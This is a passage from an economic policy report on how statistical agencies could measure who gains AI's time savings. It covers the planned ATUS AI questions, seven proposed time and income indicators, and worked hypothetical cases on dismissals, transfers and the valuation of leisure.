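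The first round of comments closed on 8 September. The bureau must then send its request, with a reply to each comment, to the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the bureau was still seeking that approval in July. According to the American Economic Association, a second comment period follows, and the office aims to decide within 30 days of its close. The second period usually lasts 30 days, so starting the survey on 1 January would require a second notice by early November, unless the office decides faster than its target.

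Money could also be a problem. Sponsors pay for extra sets of ATUS questions, according to Woods and Denton. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists an online diary and new software in its plans for ATUS, but no AI questions. The request would cut the bureau's budget by $40.5 million, or nearly 6%, and give priority to the main economic indicators, which do not include ATUS, and to statistics that laws require or use. Congress may not agree to the cut, since for 2026 it gave the bureau $60 million more than the administration requested. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes a bill that would write ATUS into law and require a yearly government report on AI and the workforce for ten years.

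If the questions go ahead, the survey will detect only fairly large differences. The bureau plans about 600 interviews a month, or 14,400 over two years. If 60% of respondents have jobs and 39% of those workers use AI, about 3,400 users can be compared with 5,250 non-users. With the spread assumed earlier, and allowing for weekend weighting, the smallest detectable difference in leisure is about 1.4 hours a week. Surveys suggest that AI saves users one to three hours a week at work, so the difference would show only if many users took most of that time as leisure. Users are also better educated and better paid than non-users, and had less leisure before AI existed.

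### What other agencies plan

The US already has surveys of the time AI saves at work. In March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those who had used it in the previous week, a quarter thought it had saved them less than an hour, and 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours. Bick and colleagues have asked similar questions in their survey since August 2024.

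*Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes adding three monthly AI questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS) and a longer set once a year. In the yearly set, respondents would estimate how many more hours they would need each week to do the same work without AI. None of the proposed questions covers what respondents did with those hours, so the answers would measure the time saved but not show who benefited from it.

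In Europe, Eurostat has coordinated diary surveys about once a decade, and Britain's Office for National Statistics has collected online diaries since 2020. The OECD compiles countries' results, but it depends on the surveys each country chooses to run.

An expert group that the UN Secretary-General appointed in 2025 published *Counting What Counts* (2026) in May, with 31 indicators to accompany GDP as a measure of progress, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure*. Member states began discussing the report in June. IISD's *Expert Group on Well-being Measurement Proposes Work Programme for 2026* describes a separate technical group that plans a first version of a framework for measuring well-being and has written briefing notes on work and "digital well-being". The UN wants indicators that every country can use, and time diaries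 are a poor basis for those because most countries that collect them do so only every few years.

### Seven indicators

Six of the seven indicators in the table use time. Agencies already publish the data needed for some indicators, but for others somebody would have to collect new data.

| Indicator and formula | Source and frequency | Status | Main way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours per adult by income group: H = e × h | CPS, monthly | Data exist; the split below is a proposal | Grouping people by current income moves those who lose jobs into the bottom group |
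| Share of saved time that workers keep: K = F/S | Surveys of AI users, quarterly | Proposal | Nobody asks the people whom AI replaced |
| Four-way table: number of people by change in income and change in leisure | A survey that re-interviews the same people, yearly | Proposal | A small loss counts the same as a large one |
| Joint time and income poverty: share of people in households where Y < P + pD | Income survey combined with diaries, yearly | Researchers' measure; not an official US statistic | Results depend heavily on the thresholds |
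| Hours of work needed to buy a fixed basket: B = (C − y)/w | Prices and wages, monthly; other income, yearly | Proposal based on published data | The average wage rises when low-paid people lose their jobs |
| Unpaid work by sex and AI use: U(users) − U(non-users), for women and for men | ATUS, yearly | Possible if the AI questions go ahead | Users differ from non-users in other ways |
| Ownership of capital: each group's share of business wealth | Federal Reserve accounts, quarterly | Exists | Share prices change wealth before anyone receives income |

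In the first formula, e is the share of adults with jobs and h is the average weekly hours of those who have one. A change in paid hours per adult then splits into job loss and shorter hours:

ΔH = Δe × h̄ + ē × Δh

A fall in paid hours per adult can be split into job loss and a shorter working week by multiplying the change in each by the average of the other before and after. If employment falls from 60% to 57% of adults and the working week from 38 hours to 37, paid hours per adult fall by 1.71 a week. Job loss accounts for 0.03 × 37.5, or about 1.13 hours, and the shorter week for 0.585 × 1, or about 0.58. This is best calculated for people aged 25 to 54, because including students and pensioners would make the result harder to interpret.

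To avoid the problem with income groups, statisticians can sort people by what they earned a year earlier. The CPS interviews each household for four months and again for the same four months a year later, collecting earnings data both times. But it doesn't follow people who move, and its estimates are getting less precise. A change in the monthly unemployment rate now has to reach 0.3 percentage points (about half a million people), up from 0.2, to meet the bureau's standard for statistical significance.

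The Foundation for American Innovation suggests a larger source, the quarterly earnings reports that employers already file with state unemployment insurance agencies for nearly every employee. Most states don't require these reports to include occupation or hours. If they all did, researchers could follow the pay and hours of almost all American employees from one quarter to the next. The data would still leave out the self-employed and anyone who stops working.

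For the second indicator, S is the hours AI saves a worker each week and F is the resulting drop in hours spent on the job. Idle time at work should be reported separately. If a clerk saves two hours, leaves half an hour earlier on Friday and spends another half-hour chatting at her desk, 25% of the saved time becomes time off and 25% becomes idle time. She spends the other hour on more work, which may or may not be paid.

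In the poverty formula, Y is the household's income, P is the poverty line, D is the household's weekly time deficit as the Levy Institute calculates it, and p is the price of an hour of hired help. For the basket, C is the cost of the goods, y is income from sources other than work, and w is the hourly wage. Without y, basket hours are only the inverse of the real wage, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes every month. Including y makes the indicator useful because it then shows how much people still need to work. Basket hours are also the only one of the seven indicators that directly records the gain when AI makes things cheaper.

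### Why the four-way table needs the same people twice

The four-way table counts how many people gained both income and leisure, how many lost both, and how many gained one and lost the other. Surveys that interview different people each year can't fill it in.

Suppose one year's survey finds a person with $600 a week and 40 hours of leisure and another with $1,000 and 30 hours. The next year's survey finds one with $700 and 45 hours and another with $1,100 and 35 hours. If the lower earner is the same person in both years, each person gained $100 and five hours. If they swapped places, the first gained $500 and lost five hours, while the second lost $300 and gained 15 hours. The survey data would be the same in both cases.

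Following people over time also takes more than a single diary each year, because one year's diary may fall on a working day and the next on a day off. Either people fill in a week of diaries each time, which few will do, or interviewers ask about their usual week, which introduces errors.

The US has surveys that follow the same people over time, but their participants are too old for studying newcomers to AI-exposed jobs. The National Longitudinal Surveys follow one group born between 1957 and 1964 and another born between 1980 and 1984. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been preparing a third survey, of young people. The Foundation for American Innovation says it would be especially useful for studying early careers and wants AI questions added before interviews start in 2027. The bureau's budget request would suspend that survey to save $14.5 million. If Congress agrees, it would be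 suspending the survey best suited to tracking workers under 30, the group whose numbers have fallen most clearly in exposed occupations.

### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. An hour of work produces $30 of output, so weekly output is $120,000. The workers get $80,000 of this and the owners, who live elsewhere, get $40,000. Ten workers are lone parents with three children each, and the other 90 live alone. AI then raises output per hour to $45, and the firms need only 3,200 hours of work a week instead of 4,000. Weekly output rises to $144,000.

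In the first case, AI raises pay and shortens hours. Everyone works 32 hours at $30 an hour and takes home $960 a week. In the second, the firms dismiss 20 people, including two of the lone parents, and the other 80 keep their old hours and pay. The government taxes profits to give each dismissed person $600 a week. The third case is the same as the second, except that the dismissed people receive nothing.

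To calculate the poverty rates, we assume a weekly poverty line of $640 for lone parents and $310 for people living alone. A lone parent needs 92 hours a week for personal care and 55 for household work, and commutes for five. With a 40-hour job, she is 24 hours short. Replacing those hours at $15 each would cost $360, so her adjusted poverty line is $1,000. For unpaid work, we assume that people do no more of it when their work week is shortened, as in Japan and Korea, and that dismissed workers spend three of every ten lost work hours on it, as Americans did in the Great Recession.

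| Per week | Before AI | Higher pay, shorter week | Dismissals with transfers | Dismissals without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $120,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Paid hours per adult | 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Fall in paid hours due to job loss | – | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Saved time kept as time off, people still in work | – | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| People with more income and more leisure | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
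| People with less income and more leisure | – | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| People in jobs or dismissed who are poor by income alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| The same, by time and income | 10 | 0 | 10 | 28 |
| Hours of work to buy a $600 basket, people in work | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Change in unpaid work per adult, hours | – | 0 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Profit after the tax for transfers | $40,000 | $48,000 | $68,000 | $80,000 |

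Output and average paid hours are identical in all three cases, so neither GDP nor paid hours per adult distinguishes them. Average weekly leisure rises by 8 hours when the week gets shorter and by 5.6 after either kind of dismissal, because dismissed workers spend some of their lost hours on unpaid work. Judged by average leisure, the dismissals therefore look like a slightly smaller gain of the same kind. Splitting the fall in hours separates the shorter week from the dismissals, but not the two kinds of dismissal from each other, because a transfer changes nobody's working hours.

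The share of saved time that workers keep depends on who is counted. Producing the old output would now take 2,667 hours a week, so AI saves 1,333. In every case, people work 800 fewer hours, which is 60% of the time saved. An economist who divided the town's totals would conclude that workers kept 60% of the saved time, even where firms had dismissed a fifth of them. The difference appears only when the share is calculated among people still in work.

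The four-way table puts dismissed workers in the same cell whether they lose $200 a week or $800, so each cell also needs to show the typical change in income. Basket hours miss this difference too when calculated only for people with jobs. Counting other income would help, since a $600 transfer covers the whole basket. Basket hours can even show a false gain. If the 20 dismissed workers had earned $15 an hour and the others $21.25, the dismissals would raise the average wage from $20 to $21.25 and reduce basket hours from 30 to about 28, though nobody got a raise.

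Measuring poverty by both time and income separates all three cases. It also records the shorter week as a large gain for the lone parents, whose time deficit shrinks to 16 hours and whose pay now exceeds their adjusted poverty line of $880. Measuring poverty by income alone misses that gain. But the joint rate is 10% both before AI and after the dismissals with transfers, even though two of the ten lone parents now have plenty of time and too little money, while the other eight are still short of time. Anyone publishing the rate should list the two groups separately.

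Measuring unpaid work adds little in these cases, because they concern AI at work. It is meant to capture the effects of AI use at home, for instance if women who use AI spent less time on household administration while the men they live with did not.

An agency that could track only two of these indicators would learn most from the split of paid hours and the joint poverty rate. Together they give each case a different result, and both can be calculated from existing surveys. But they would fail if the town's firms dismissed 20 people and hired 20 others from outside the workforce at the same pay. Employment, average hours and, if the two groups were alike, poverty would stay the same, and only the four-way table would show that 40 people had gained or lost a job.

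### When wages no longer measure the value of time

Advanced AI could make the market wage useless for valuing leisure. If an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work for $2, a client who doesn't care who does it will not pay a person more than $2. If the same happened in most jobs, wages could fall close to the cost of running the AI.

Suppose a woman earns $800 for a 40-hour week and has 60 hours of leisure, valued at her $20 wage. Her income and leisure together come to $2,000. AI then drives her wage down to $2, but she receives a dividend of $1,200 a week from a fund of AI companies, and she stops working. Her 100 free hours are now worth $200 at the $2 wage, so the total is $1,400. Valuing leisure at the market wage therefore records a 30% loss, even though her money income has risen by half and she has 40 more free hours a week.

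The wage is a good measure of what an hour is worth only while people work and can choose their hours, and the woman with the dividend has stopped working. In the labour-supply model used earlier, an extra hour off is worth b × c/l to her, where b is the weight she puts on leisure, c her spending and l her free hours. That is 1.5 × 1,200/100, or $18, which is nine times the hourly wage an employer would pay her.

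The simplest replacement is to value everyone's free time at the same fixed price, such as the median wage before AI, adjusted for inflation. This has the same advantage as measuring GDP in constant prices, because a fall in the price can no longer look like a loss of leisure. However, it values the hundredth free hour as highly as the tenth, so it exaggerates the gain when people have a lot of free time.

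A second replacement is the measure from the earlier labour-supply table, the spending that would leave a person equally well off with a 40-hour week:

c* = c × (l/60)^b

No wage appears in the formula. The woman's result rises from $800 to $2,582. But b has to come from choices people made when their wages still mattered, and the formula treats all free time as chosen. Leisure in this model includes housework, so the dismissed workers in the second case have 100 hours of it. With their $600 transfer, the formula gives $1,291, well above their previous $800, and implies that $372 would have compensated them. Leaving out the 12 hours they add in unpaid work changes these figures to $1,066 and $450. Mas and Pallais find that time without a job is worth 58% of full-time earnings, which implies a transfer of $336. None of these figures allows much for the colleagues, status and sense of purpose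 that people lose with a job, so a government that relied on them would probably pay too little.

Researchers could also keep directly measuring how much money people would accept to give up free time. Mas and Pallais did this with real job offers, a method that would stop working if few employers wanted to hire. A research team could instead offer to pay people to give up some free time, varying the amount at random. The results would still depend on income, since someone living on $200 a week will accept less than someone living on $1,200.

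The safest choice is to publish hours and dollars side by side, as the four-way table does, without converting hours into dollars. If a government needs a single figure, a formula like the second one is a better way to value hours than the market wage, as long as the government publishes results for several values of b.

Falling wages would distort other indicators too. At $2 an hour, the $600 basket takes 300 hours of work, and a week has only 168. Subtracting other income from the price of the basket fixes this for anyone whose dividend or transfer covers it. In the poverty measure, replacing a lone parent's 24-hour time deficit would cost $48 instead of $360, and she might no longer count as poor. That would be correct if she could hire help at that price, but AI might drive down the pay of office workers long before anything could look after her children for $2 an hour.

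### Ownership of capital

In the earlier example of the town where the firms dismiss 20 people and pay them nothing, profits are $80,000 a week. If the 100 workers had owned the firms equally from the start, each would have received $800 a week in wages and $400 in profit before AI. Afterwards, each dismissed worker would receive $800 a week in profit, as much as their old wage, without working. Their time diaries would match those of dismissed workers with no shares, except perhaps in how they used the free hours.

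Income surveys miss some of what owners gain from AI. Companies often keep profits and invest them, so an owner can become much richer in a year without receiving any income. The Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts estimate how much of US business wealth each group owns, based on a detailed survey every three years. These estimates respond quickly to share prices, so if investors become more optimistic about AI, they show a large gain to shareholders before the companies have earned anything, and a fall in the market can wipe it out. Profit is steadier, so it helps to track it alongside wealth. Neither measure shows whether the owners live in the country where the jobs disappeared.

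Ownership matters more the further wages fall. If AI did all the paid work in the town and the owners received the whole output, every adult would work zero paid hours and have almost the same amount of leisure. The former workers would share $144,000 a week if they owned the firms, but would have no income if they owned nothing and received no transfers. The time statistics would show the same near-equality in both cases.
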